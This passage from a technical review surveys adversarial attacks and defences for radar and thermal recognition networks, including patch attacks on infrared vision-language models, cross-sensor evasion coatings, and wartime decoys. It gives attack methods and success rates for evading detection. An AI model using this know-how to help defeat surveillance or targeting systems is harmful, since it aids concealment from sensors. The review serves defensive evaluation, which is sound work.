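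The experiment favours the attacker in several ways. Each change comes from a simulated image of the same vehicle at nearly the same viewing angle as the image under attack. The surrogate also has the same ten classes as the target, though an outsider might not know those classes. The experiment may also favour the defender in one way, because Peng and colleagues had so little data that they tested the target networks on their training images, where networks are usually most confident.

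Adding speckle to the simulated training images, or blurring them, hardly affected TEA, but training the surrogate and the targets on different random 70 per cent samples of their data weakened the attacks. Peng and colleagues conclude that the simulation mainly has to reproduce the vehicle's reflecting structure accurately.

A later method, *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems’ Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* (2025), extends the same approach. Despite its title, the method strengthens the attack, presumably so that designers can test their systems against it. Between TEA's two stages, FUA adds another round of retraining on an evenly spread substitute data set, with a loss that smooths the boundaries between classes. In the reported experiments, FUA outperformed earlier methods with various attack algorithms.

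### One radar pattern for every image

An attacker who doesn't know which vehicle the radar will image, or from where, may prefer a universal perturbation, a single pattern applied to every image. In Peng and colleagues' test with simulated data, two such patterns fooled the target networks on 28.15 and 25.69 per cent of measured images. PGD, which computed a new change for each image, fooled them on 24.97 per cent. Tailoring the change to each image apparently gains little when the gradient is unreliable.

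*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* computed a universal pattern without the target's training images or weights, and the pattern reached 64.6 per cent. The difference may be due mostly to the target networks. Uniform noise alone, at the second-weakest strength in that study, fooled its eight networks on 27 per cent of images on average, but noise had almost no effect on the SAMPLE networks. The computed pattern's contribution is clearer at the weakest strength, where it fooled the networks on 36 per cent of images and uniform noise fooled them on 9 per cent.

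According to the study, the pattern activates features that the networks wrongly associate with a few classes, and these combine with the vehicle's real features. The pattern was made using a single substitute network, yet it shifted predictions towards the BMP-2 in all eight targets. This suggests that the networks had learned similar false cues. An attacker can exploit these cues without knowing which network is in use, though it is harder to choose which wrong class the network predicts.

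### Searching with a thermal detector's scores

Gradients matter less for thermal patches, because a patch that someone can actually make has few adjustable parts. In digital tests, the cut-out patch that Wei, Yu and Huang shaped with gradients hid 93.60 per cent of people, and AdvIC, which used only the detector's scores, hid 94.8 per cent. These results show that a search without gradients can find a very effective pattern, but not that the two methods are equally good, because the detectors and patch areas differed.

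Gradients also require every step from the pattern to the score to be differentiable, as the drawing software for the car stickers is. A search can use any simulator, or even a real camera, as long as the attacker gets a score for each pattern.

The drawback is the number of queries required. AdvIC needs about 68 to fit its curves to one picture, but UPPA searches for one pattern to use on all pictures and tests 500 candidates on each. With 1,000 pictures, that would be 500,000 queries, which would take just under three hours on a detector that handles 50 images a second.

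Querying a detector repeatedly is easy if the attacker owns it. To query a camera on someone else's fence, the attacker would have to send a person past it in a new patch each time, and might learn only whether a guard appeared. "Black-box" in these papers therefore usually means that the attacker has a copy of the detector, or unlimited digital access to it, but doesn't use its weights. This assumption is realistic for a commercial detector that anyone can buy. For a secret system, attackers would have to search on a substitute and rely on the attack transferring to the real system, as with radar.

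### Models that describe thermal images in words

Some newer systems, called vision-language models, answer questions about a thermal image or write a caption for it. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a language model turns the features into text. Many of these systems reuse one of a few publicly released encoders, such as those of the CLIP family, trained to match images with descriptions. Three attacks from 2026 target vision-language models adapted to infrared images, and each assumes a different level of access.

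In *InfraPatch* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker knows all of the model's weights, the question it is asked and the image. The attacker may change a grey square covering about 5 per cent of the image and tries to make the model report a giraffe. For each image, the attack tries up to five random positions for ten gradient steps each and stops at the first success. If none works, it continues from the most promising position for up to 290 more steps.

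The attack succeeds if a classifier picks "giraffe", a caption mentions one, or a model that had correctly answered that there was no giraffe now answers that there is one. Across ten models, it succeeded on 86 to 100 per cent of images. Software generated the 300 images by converting ordinary photographs into infrared-style pictures. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the patch would transfer to another model or work in front of a camera. The result shows that the models have little protection against an attacker who knows everything about them.

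In *InfraQR* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has the weights of an image encoder but never queries the captioning models. The adversarial patch is a QR-like grid covering less than 3 per cent of the image. It sits at the edge of the image, away from the main object, so it doesn't work by covering the object.

Li and colleagues' InfraQR attack cut the accuracy of OpenAI's version of CLIP from 98.67 to 0.70 per cent when it targeted the encoder itself, used as a classifier. HOTCOLD blocks, AdvIC curves and a third pattern designed for thermal detectors, placed in the same position, left accuracy between 86.85 and 96.98 per cent. InfraQR can adjust 294 grid cells by following the gradient, which gives it far more freedom than a few blocks or curves. The comparison also puts the older designs at a disadvantage because they were meant to be worn on a body.

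The effect was smaller on captioning models. Li and colleagues had another language model compare captions written before and after the attack, and the similarity score fell by 7.5 to 33 points out of 100. InfraQR did the most damage in four of the six tests, and AdvIC did slightly more in the other two. InfraQR's lead on encoders therefore mostly disappeared when the patch had to transfer.

For question answering, the attacker was also given the question and its correct answer, and accuracy fell by 11 to 17 points from a starting level of 61 to 69 per cent. Each captioning or question-answering model is grouped with the same image encoder that served as the surrogate, so the attacker in effect knew the model's image encoder but not the part that produces text. The attack is purely digital, and Li and colleagues don't say whether a thermal camera recorded their 300 images.

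*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents UCGP, the only one of the three attacks with a physical test. The attacker can see the encoder's features for any image, but not its weights or gradients. An outsider would normally have much less access to a finished system, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge by describing their setup as one for auditing models.

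The attack first collects the features of many ordinary images of people and finds their average, μ, and the main directions in which they vary, *U*. These directions capture normal differences such as pose and size. It then looks for a patch that pushes an image's features *z′* out of that normal range, measured by

$$r=\big\|(I-UU^{\top})(z'-\mu)\big\|^{2}$$

The matrix *I* − *UUᵀ* removes movement along the normal directions, so a person who looks larger or sits down adds almost nothing to *r*. The full objective also rewards patches that disrupt which images the encoder places close together, and penalises patches that are large or contrast strongly with their surroundings.

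The patch is a grid of curved lines, found by a search that needs no gradients and tests 50 candidates in each of 100 generations. A single patch used on all images made the adapted version of OpenAI's CLIP classify 94.33 per cent of them as something other than "person". Three older thermal designs, retuned for the same goal, succeeded on 19 to 23 per cent. Success on the other three encoders ranged from 34.33 to 61.67 per cent.

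The physical test used cold patches under an outer garment and a real thermal camera. The model did not output "person" in 70.76 per cent of frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11 metres, and 73.96 per cent outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 metres. Each scene gave 80 to 90 seconds of video, sampled three times a second, so neighbouring frames are strongly correlated.

The main digital tests used infrared-style images synthesised from photographs, but Hu and colleagues also applied the patches to four data sets of thermal recordings. The patch tuned on synthetic images still fooled OpenAI's CLIP on 93 to 100 per cent of recorded images. For OpenCLIP, a different encoder, the success rate fell from 61.67 per cent on synthetic images to between 15 and 26 per cent on recorded ones. Results on synthetic infrared images are therefore a poor guide to how some encoders behave with a real camera.

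The transfer tests by Hu and colleagues show most clearly how much an attacker gains by knowing the encoder. They tuned patches on each of four encoders and five data sets, then tried each patch on all four encoders. Patches succeeded on about 60 per cent of images on average against the encoder they were tuned on, and about 17 per cent against the others. The average that Hu and colleagues report for each patch includes the encoder it was tuned on, which makes the patches seem to transfer better than they do.

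### When does secrecy protect a model?

Secrecy helps most when it covers the training images and the encoder as well as the weights. An owner who fine-tunes a public detector on FLIR, or builds on a well-known encoder, gives an attacker a good starting point for a surrogate, even if the final weights stay secret. Privately recorded data and a less common design make the surrogate worse. Against digital attacks on radar classifiers, secret training data roughly halved the attacker's success, though TEA recovered much of the loss.

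Keeping a model secret also leaves attackers unsure whether their attack will work. With three scattering centres, the attack would succeed 35 per cent of the time on average, and a commander deciding whether to rely on it couldn't tell from a surrogate when it would fail. Testing on several surrogates can reduce the uncertainty, but a pattern that fools all of them may still fail on the real system.

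The protection that secrecy provides can be lost suddenly. An attacker who captures a drone with the recogniser on board, or copies the model from a contractor, gets the weights and can test attacks in private. The owner may not know this has happened. Secrecy also doesn't protect a network that fails under random noise, because an attacker can exploit that weakness without knowing anything about the network.

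Information about the sensor may be worth guarding as carefully as the model, since even an attacker who has the weights does much worse without knowing the radar's direction. A satellite's orbit is easy to predict, but an aircraft can change its approach on each flight, so the same recogniser could be harder to fool on an aircraft, even if the attacker knew equally little about the network in both cases.

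## Which defences hold?

Several defences restore most of a recogniser's accuracy against the attacks described so far, but researchers have tested many of them only against attackers who did not know the defence was there. An attacker who knows about the defence can compute the attack with it in place, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences for ordinary image classifiers and found that seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient. Their adaptive attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. A high score for a defence is therefore weak evidence that it works unless the attack took the defence into account.

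### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Its objective has one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights and *D* is the training data. The inner part is a search for the change δ, no larger than ε at any pixel, that most raises the loss on an image. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these altered images. In practice, training runs a few steps of PGD on each image, updates the weights once, and attacks the next images using the new weights.

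The four-pixel classifier described earlier shows the effect. It gave the tank image a 65 per cent probability of being a tank, which is a loss of 0.44 when the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. FGSM cut the probability to 45 per cent, raising the loss to 0.80. Ordinary training would adjust the weights to lower the 0.44, while adversarial training adjusts them to lower the 0.80. The gap between the two losses grows with the size of the weights, so adversarial training also shrinks the weights on pixels that help little. The network then depends more on differences too large for the attacker to erase.

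Adversarial training with ten PGD steps adds ten gradient calculations to every weight update, so it takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The trained networks also tend to lose some accuracy on unaltered images, and they often need to be larger to do well on both altered and unaltered ones.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained three radar classifiers this way and then made them small enough for limited hardware. (Ye also led the work on the on-target scatterer attack.) During training, they used ten steps of PGD with changes of up to eight grey levels out of 255, and for testing they used 20 steps with the same limit. These are the results on MSTAR, in per cent of images classified correctly:

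| Network | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Under PGD, after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57 | 75.71 | 73.77 |
| AlexNet | 92.29 | 75.42 | 73.11 |
| Two-Stream | 94.76 | 83.79 | 82.47 |

PGD therefore overturned roughly 12 to 22 per cent of the networks' correct answers before compression. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, PGD with changes of a similar size fooled ordinarily trained networks on 72.95 per cent of images. The comparison is rough because the networks and data splits differ, but those differences can't explain the whole gap. The test is also adaptive, since PGD used the trained networks' own weights. A wider set of attacks would probably lower the networks' accuracy under attack somewhat.

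It is harder to tell how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, because the study starts from the adversarially trained network and doesn't show what ordinary training would have achieved. AlexNet's 92.29 per cent is several points below what networks usually reach on MSTAR.

Compression matters because a satellite or drone has little computing power. *ARMOR* removes a network's channels (each computes one feature map) one at a time. For each channel, it divides the time or memory the chip would save by an estimate of how much the network relies on that channel, and it removes the channel with the highest ratio. After each removal it attacks the network again, and it stops once accuracy under attack has dropped by more than 5% of its starting value. It then runs a short round of further adversarial training and stores most weights as 8-bit numbers.

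Compression shrank AlexNet from 228 to 12.5 megabytes and lowered its accuracy under PGD by 2.3 points. The compressed network took 0.22 milliseconds per image on a reconfigurable chip, while the uncompressed one took 1.08 on a graphics processor. On a smaller chip, comparable to those built for use in space, the version that Wickramasinghe and colleagues optimised for speed took 0.49 milliseconds and kept 71.59 per cent accuracy under attack. Most of the computing for adversarial training is therefore done on the owner's computers before deployment, and much less on the aircraft or satellite.

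The three networks did much worse on ships. Trained on 500 images of five types of ship, they classified only 45 to 55 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 39 to 42 per cent under PGD. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the low baseline to difficult data, including very uneven numbers of images per type. Averaged over the three networks, the attack overturned about 18 per cent of correct answers, close to the 17 per cent on MSTAR, but a classifier that is wrong about half the time is of little use even if an attack changes few of its answers.

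Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *ARMOR* trains against changes of up to eight grey levels per pixel, whereas an added reflector changes about 50 pixels, some of them by far more than that. The study tests only PGD, so it doesn't show how the networks would handle scattering centres. Peng and colleagues had already trained on the centres that SMGAA generates, and they report that this was an effective defence against such centres. The full SMGAA search uses up to 9,000 gradient calculations per image (90 rounds from 100 starting points), so training this way on a large data set would probably require a shortened version.

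Results on MSTAR also call for caution because a model can seem robust by relying on the background instead of the vehicle's echoes, which Zhang and colleagues call "negative robustness". A classifier that recognises a T-72 by the ground beside it could withstand reflectors on the tank and still fail when the tank is somewhere else. Testing the defended network on vehicles in new places would reveal this, but MSTAR has almost no such images.

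### Voting over generated views

An older defence, randomised smoothing, adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. It mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result, but it works only if the classifier can handle the noise, which many radar classifiers can't.

Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, replaced the noise with changes of viewpoint. Their method has four steps:

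1. Take the radar chip, which an attacker may have altered, and the azimuth and elevation from which the radar recorded it.
2. Pick up to ten other viewing directions at random from those in the training data.
3. Have a generative model draw the same vehicle as the radar would record it from each of these directions.
4. Classify every drawing and return the most common label.

The generative model first converts the chip into a three-dimensional block of features. To draw a new view, it traces rays through the block from the new direction and adds up the features along each ray to get a rough flat picture. Guided by that picture, a diffusion model then turns random noise into a radar chip by removing the noise in small steps. The new views should keep the vehicle's identity but not the attacker's small pixel changes, because those changes don't correspond to anything in the scene.

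The tests used MSTAR chips from ten classes, and gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | 1 view | 5 views | 10 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00 | 85.09 | 92.36 | 94.72 |
| PGD, strength 0.001 | 44.04 | 82.90 | 90.90 | 95.45 |
| PGD, strength 0.005 | 0.00 | 82.36 | 91.81 | 94.18 |
| On-target scatterer attack, 1 centre | 59.19 | 82.45 | 87.45 | 90.90 |
| On-target scatterer attack, 3 centres | 30.51 | 75.27 | 84.54 | 85.63 |

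PGD at strength 0.005 reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, while voting over ten views kept accuracy at about 94 per cent, nearly the same as with no attack. When the attack added three scattering centres, voting raised accuracy from 30.51 to 85.63 per cent. Randomised smoothing did far worse. With its faintest noise, accuracy was 0 per cent under the stronger PGD attack, and noise of about five grey levels out of 255 reduced accuracy to 20 per cent even with no attack.

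However, Brignac and colleagues computed every attack against the undefended classifier, then passed the altered images through the defence. They leave attacks by someone who knows about the defence to future work. The 94 per cent is therefore the accuracy against an attacker who has the classifier's weights but does not know about the generator, and it is better read as an upper limit on the accuracy against an informed attacker.

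An informed attacker would target the generator, which is also a neural network. The attacker could compute gradients through the drawing step, or through an approximation of it, and average them over random viewing directions, as designers of physical patches average over camera angles. Changing the block of features enough to make it resemble a different vehicle would be especially damaging, because all ten drawings would then show the wrong vehicle and the vote would select it. These experiments don't establish how large a change that would take.

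There is some evidence that the views share errors. If each view were classified correctly 85 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be correct about 97 per cent of the time, but the measured accuracy was 92.36 per cent. All the views are generated from one altered chip, so an error the generator makes on that chip can affect all of them.

The attacks were also weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.005 is 1.3 grey levels out of 255, about a sixth of the limit in *ARMOR*. Almost any method that redraws the image should remove such a faint change. The scattering centres are a harder test because they look like something a radar could record. Accuracy with ten views fell from 90.90 per cent with one centre to 88.00 with two and 85.63 with three, so some of the attacker's signal evidently passes through the generator.

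The baseline figures are also inconsistent. Brignac and colleagues say they used 500 images, but their percentages fit 550. Those for the undefended classifier under attack fit 495, which is 90 per cent of 550 and so probably the number it classified correctly before the attack. More puzzlingly, randomised smoothing with noise of half a grey level scored 99.45 per cent on unaltered images, against 90.00 per cent for the same classifier without noise. Noise that faint should hardly change any answers. If the classifier's real accuracy is nearer 99 per cent, then voting over ten views lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about five points, whereas the study reports a gain of nearly five.

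The generator needs the vehicle's orientation relative to the radar. In the field, a radar records its own position relative to the ground, but not which way an unknown vehicle is facing. Each classification also takes ten runs of a diffusion model and ten of the classifier, which would be hard to fit on the kind of small chip that *ARMOR* was designed for.

### Training a thermal detector to expect patches

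Thermal patches have few shapes and grey levels, which should make them easier to prepare for. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) trained the detector YOLOv5 on FLIR street images with random squares pasted onto them, without computing any attacks. Some squares were blank, some were negatives of the area they covered, and some were random noise. The detector also learned a second class, "patch", so that it draws boxes around patches as well as people. They call the method patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD).

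These are the average precision scores for detecting people, in per cent:

| Patch on the person | Ordinary training | POD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| Random noise | 64.4 | 80.8 |
| Detailed pattern, impossible to make in infrared | 20.7 | 79.0 |
| HOTCOLD blocks | 36.2 | 76.4 |
| Cut-out patch (different data set) | 50.1 | 91.3 |

Unlike most adversarial training, POD didn't lower the score on unpatched people, and it took no longer than ordinary training. A version that computed new attack patches during training took five times as long and did about as well against HOTCOLD blocks. With POD, those blocks lowered the detector's score only about four points more than random noise did, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from hiding part of the body rather than from how the blocks are arranged.

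The variety of the squares used in training mattered. A detector trained with blank squares alone scored 41.1 per cent against the detailed pattern, while one trained on negatives alone scored 78.0 per cent. Training the detector to find patches as a second class also helped. Without that class, it scored 50.9 per cent against the same pattern.

A box marked "patch" is itself useful, since it can alert a guard that someone may be trying to hide. But the scores cover only the detection of people, so they don't show how often the detector would mistake a bag or a wet jacket for a patch. The main test set is also small, with 84 images containing 154 people, all more than 120 pixels tall.

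Strack and colleagues simulated the patches digitally and don't say whether they recomputed the patches against the retrained detector. An attacker with a copy of that detector could search for a shape that lowers its scores for both people and patches. Retraining also brought the detector close to its normal score in an earlier digital test of this kind of defence, described with the HOTCOLD attack. Neither result shows how well retraining works once an attacker adapts to it.

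### Finding the patch and painting it out

Some defences clean the image instead of changing the detector. Blurring and compression do little against thermal patches, probably because they remove fine detail and a patch of one even grey level has none. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested five simple filters against the cut-out aerogel patch, which hid 84.4 per cent of people from YOLOv3. Four filters left that rate above 82 per cent. The strongest, which smooths the whole image, lowered it to 73.4 per cent but also made the detector miss 10.2 per cent of people wearing no patch.

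DIFFender uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures. It adds a large amount of noise to the image, then uses the model to restore it twice, once with a text prompt tuned to find patches and once with an empty prompt. The two restorations match across most of the scene but differ where the patch is, apparently because the patch doesn't resemble anything the model learned. DIFFender repeats the comparison three times, averages the differences, marks the areas that stand out, and repaints them with the same model. For thermal images, it uses prompts tuned on a few examples, with added terms for heat patterns and edges.

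After images had passed through the untuned DIFFender, the detector missed 42.2 per cent of unpatched people. The tuned version reduced this to 7.0 per cent and lowered the success rate of the cut-out patch from 84.4 to 14.8 per cent. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, the patch's success rate fell from 86.7 to 17.2 per cent.

A loss of 7 per cent on people without patches can outweigh the benefit of repainting. If one visitor in 1,000 wears a patch, repainting every image would make the detector miss about 100 ordinary visitors for each additional wearer it found. The owner could avoid most of these misses by running the detector on both the original and the repainted image and accepting a detection from either, although that would add false alarms.

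Wei, Kang and colleagues also filmed a person wearing a real patch. DIFFender cut the attack's success rate from 76.6 to 19.5 per cent when the person faced the camera, and from 53.9 to 28.9 per cent at 30 degrees. The improvement was smaller at 30 degrees partly because the attack was already weaker at that angle.

Adaptive attacks on DIFFender have been tested only on ordinary photographs. Against two kinds of patch computed with knowledge of the defence, a classifier protected by DIFFender was 88.3 and 71.9 per cent accurate, compared with 0 and 8.2 per cent without it. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that DIFFender would work on thermal images, which have less texture and in which a patch may look much like a cold pocket or a bag. *Thermal Topology Collapse*, which introduced the UPPA attack, reports that defences based on image restoration had difficulty removing the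 attack's curved cold blocks. Attacks whose shapes resemble ordinary variations in heat are the most likely to evade a method that searches for anomalies.

### Does a second sensor expose the attack?

A patch designed for a thermal camera often has little effect on an ordinary one, and vice versa, so using both seems sensible. The simplest way is to run a separate detector on each image and report a person if either detector finds one. If a patch hides someone from the thermal detector 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary camera's detector misses 5 per cent of people anyway, both will miss the person 4.5 per cent of the time, provided the misses are independent. However, the combined system also produces the false alarms of both detectors, and at night the ordinary camera may contribute very little.

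Researchers more often combine the two images inside one network, a method called fusion. One branch extracts features from the visible image and another from the thermal image. The network then joins the features for each candidate box and gives the box a single score.

In 2023, Kim, Yu and Ro, in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, measured how well fusion resists an attack. They used a fused detector based on Faster R-CNN and two sets of paired images, one of surveillance scenes and one of driving scenes. The scores are average precision, in per cent:

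| Attack | Surveillance | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 76.3 |
| Visible image only | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| Thermal image only | 80.9 | 64.7 |
| Both, with two patches side by side | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Both, with one laminated coating | 12.1 | 19.5 |

Attacks on a single sensor lowered the detector's score by only 7 to 14 points, so the second sensor protects against an attacker who ignores it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* that combining the sensors has disabled existing attacks on one of them. But an attack designed for both sensors removed nearly all of that protection.

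The coating works because the ordinary camera records a printed pattern through a transparent, low-emissivity window film, while the thermal camera records the film itself. The search adjusts both patterns together to lower each branch's score and the final combined score, and it accounts for the film slightly changing the print's colours. An earlier design, which placed a visible patch beside a thermal one, needed four times the area to get close to the same effect.

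Those results are digital. For a physical test, Kim and colleagues had a tailor make a suit with the repeated pattern. They filmed 5,400 frames of people at 6 to 12 metres, in different lighting, with the wearer turning on the spot. They report that the suit hid its wearer at several angles and distances, but they give the success rates only as curves. South Korea's defence procurement agency and its Agency for Defense Development funded the work.

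A simpler attack uses one white insulating patch cut to a particular shape. The ordinary camera records it as a white area and the thermal camera as a cold one, so the shape is all that the search has to choose. In the shorter version of their study, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, bred and selected shapes using only the scores of two separate detectors. They had to prevent the search from fooling one detector and neglecting the other, so they measured progress on each sensor as

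$$d=\frac{f(x)-f(x_{\text{adv}})}{f(x)-\tau}$$

where *f* is the detector's confidence and τ the detection threshold. A value of 1 means that the detector has just lost the person. The search then ranks each shape by the smaller of the two values.

Suppose both detectors start at 0.9 with a threshold of 0.5. One shape lowers their scores to 0.4 and 0.8, which gives progress of 1.25 and 0.25. Another lowers both to 0.6, which gives 0.75 for each. The sums are equal, but the search ranks shapes by the smaller value, so it picks the second. Ranking this way raised the success rate from 50.83 to 73.33 per cent.

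With the patch, both versions of YOLOv3, one for each sensor, missed the person in 73.33 per cent of 120 image pairs. For Faster R-CNN, the figure was 69.17 per cent. Ordinary shapes in the same position succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time. In the filmed tests, the patch fooled both detectors in 73.50 per cent of frames from the front at 4 metres, 57.00 per cent outdoors and 46.50 per cent at 30 degrees to the side.

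The patch from Wei, Huang and colleagues weakens the argument for accepting a detection from either camera. At least one detector found the person in only about a quarter of the image pairs, compared with 95.5 per cent of cases in the earlier example of a patch that works on the thermal camera alone. They used separate detectors, so their figures don't show how the patch would do against a fused network like the one Kim and colleagues attacked.

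Ordinary defences helped only partly against this patch. Smoothing the images lowered its success rate from 73.33 to 64.17 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it to 50.00 per cent. DIFFender, which removes patches, did better on thermal images, cutting the patch's success against a thermal YOLOv3 from 89.1 to 10.2 per cent. Combining patch removal with a second sensor therefore looks more promising than either alone, though none of these studies tests the combination.

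None of these studies tests an attack or a defence on thermal and SAR images of the same target. In principle, it should be hard to fool both sensors at once. Corner reflectors are usually bare metal, which can look unusually cold to a long-wave thermal camera under a clear sky, and a light insulator that hides body heat has little effect on a radar pulse. But a radar may record a vehicle from many kilometres away, while a thermal camera has to be much closer and may film it from another side an hour later. Software would have to establish that both images show the same vehicle before it could compare them.

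## What have armed forces done to mislead thermal and radar recognition?

Since 2022, Russian forces have set up radar reflectors beside bridges, laid tyres on parked bombers and repainted warships. These measures could confuse recognition software, but the press reports on them include no tests showing that any did. The closest evidence is a US military official's remark in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty with aircraft that have tyres on their wings. Nothing suggests that anyone computed these measures to fool a particular network, as designers of adversarial patches do. They are closer to ordinary camouflage and decoys, which armies used long before neural networks existed.

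### Reflectors beside bridges

Around 29 June 2022, Russia towed two barges covered in radar reflectors from its naval base at Novorossiysk to the Kerch Bridge, which joins Crimea to mainland Russia. The Black Sea Fleet normally used them as practice targets, but in *Russia Deploys Unusual Decoys To Protect Strategic Bridge To Crimea*, the naval analyst H I Sutton thought they now served as decoys to confuse Ukrainian missiles. Russian forces also tested smokescreens at the bridge, according to *Russia Seems To Be Preparing The Vital Kerch Bridge For Missile Attacks*, from the defence news site The War Zone. Satellite pictures show the barges in place on 5 September and gone by 10 September. In *Russia Removes 2 Radar Decoys Protecting Kerch Bridge*, Sutton judged that such barges had been deployed in vain, because HIMARS (a US-supplied rocket launcher) and Ukraine's other systems did not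 use radar seekers.

Russian forces placed similar reflectors near Kherson in the same summer. Ukrainian rockets had cratered the Antonivskyi road bridge over the Dnipro on 20 July and hit the nearby rail bridge on 28 July. The War Zone's *Russia Is Building ‘Ghost Bridges’ With Radar Reflectors In Ukraine* reports that after 21 July, Russian forces placed a long row of pyramid-shaped reflectors in the water beside the road bridge, and later a smaller number beside the rail bridge. SAR data seemed to show a new pontoon bridge next to the rail bridge, but ordinary satellite photographs showed that there was none.

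Calm water reflects most of a radar pulse away from the radar, so a river looks black in a SAR image. A row of reflectors across it adds bright points, and if they are closer together than the radar can resolve, they merge into a continuous strip, like a metal pontoon bridge. Random reflector layouts changed few labels in the SAIPAS simulations. Faking a bridge is simpler than changing a vehicle's label because the reflectors don't need precise placement.

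The War Zone found the purpose of the reflectors unclear and does not report whether software or a person picked out the false bridge. HIMARS rockets steer by satellite navigation and inertial sensors, not radar, and Ukraine's only radar-guided missiles at the time were anti-ship weapons, poorly suited to hitting a bridge. The reflectors could still have misled someone who chose targets from radar images, but no published evidence shows that they did.

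### Tyres on parked bombers

On 28 August 2023, a satellite photographed a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. Pictures of other tyre-covered aircraft followed, including Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 combat jet. Some observers thought the tyres were makeshift armour against the attack drones Ukraine had been sending to the base.

The War Zone (2024), in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, argued that the tyres were mainly meant to confuse missiles. The Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles that Ukraine had recently received use an infrared camera in the last stage of flight and compare its images with stored data on the target. Tyres could break up the aircraft's shape in those images. Black rubber warms quickly in the sun and radiates well, so a covered wing would probably look spotted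 by day, with less contrast late at night.

One objection is that the base seemed to be out of range of Ukraine's Neptune missile. The Aviationist (2023), in *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines*, put the base at least 600 kilometres from Ukrainian territory, while the missile could fly about 400. Some of the covered bombers also had no engines or propellers, so Russia may have been protecting aircraft that could not fly. The Aviationist added that the tyres seemed to have altered the bombers' SAR signatures. Most car tyres contain steel wire, which would explain a change in the radar echo, but a changed signature doesn't show that a recogniser would misidentify the aircraft.

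The remark about computer vision came from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. On 13 September 2024 she told a panel that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone presented this as confirmation of Russia's motive, but the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, supports a narrower claim. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of an opponent changing how something looks, and in that passage she did not name Russia, identify a model or give a failure rate.

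She was also describing an aircraft seen from above, presumably in ordinary photographs. Software that searches such photographs works differently from a missile seeker that matches one stored target. Her command uses recognition software, so her remark is fair evidence that tyres degrade some software of this kind, but it doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it extends to thermal or radar images. No published test on tyre-covered aircraft appears to answer those questions.

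### Paint, dummies and nets

Militarnyi's *Russians draw Tu-95MS strategic bombers at Engels air base* reported from satellite images that Russian forces also painted two outlines of Tu-95s on parking sites at Engels, next to a real one covered in tyres. The War Zone described a submarine silhouette with a fake sail (the tower on its back) at a naval base. Flat paint should do little against SAR, because it forms no corners and casts no shadow. A thermal camera would detect the paint mainly when the sun had warmed the dark and light areas differently, as with the printed boards in the drone tests.

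The repainting of Black Sea Fleet warships in 2023 comes closer to camouflage aimed at recognition software. Crews blacked out large parts of the hulls. The War Zone said the paint was made to suppress infrared and was "very likely" meant to stop Storm Shadow's automatic target recognition from matching the ship's outline. It based this on the timing and on how the missile works, reported no test, and added the caveat "at least that's the idea".

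General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted in August 2024 that simple dummy aircraft still work. The War Zone quotes him saying that an opponent's algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35, and that a decoy must mimic an aircraft's signature and "pattern of life", meaning the routine activity around a real aircraft, such as fuelling and maintenance. His argument is plausible for software that combines many images over time. A classifier that receives one small picture of a parked aircraft has no information about that activity, so a simple dummy might still deceive it. Allvin gave no test results.

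A heated decoy gives a thermal camera one more property to detect, while a thermal net is meant to remove the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings. In the insulating-clothing tests, plain heat suppression was much less effective than the optimised pattern, probably because the wearer still had a person's outline. A net draped loosely over a vehicle also hides the outline, so it could work better than the garment, but the thermal studies described earlier did not test one.

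### How these measures compare with optimised patterns

Tyres and reflectors require no knowledge of the model, but the user has to guess which sensor the opponent will use. In controlled tests, small measures designed without the model usually do badly, as the randomly shaped car stickers did. Larger size can make up for much of this. HOTCOLD blocks large enough to cover most of a person's front worked almost as well in random positions as in computed ones. Tyres cover much of a bomber's wing, so they may not need optimising.

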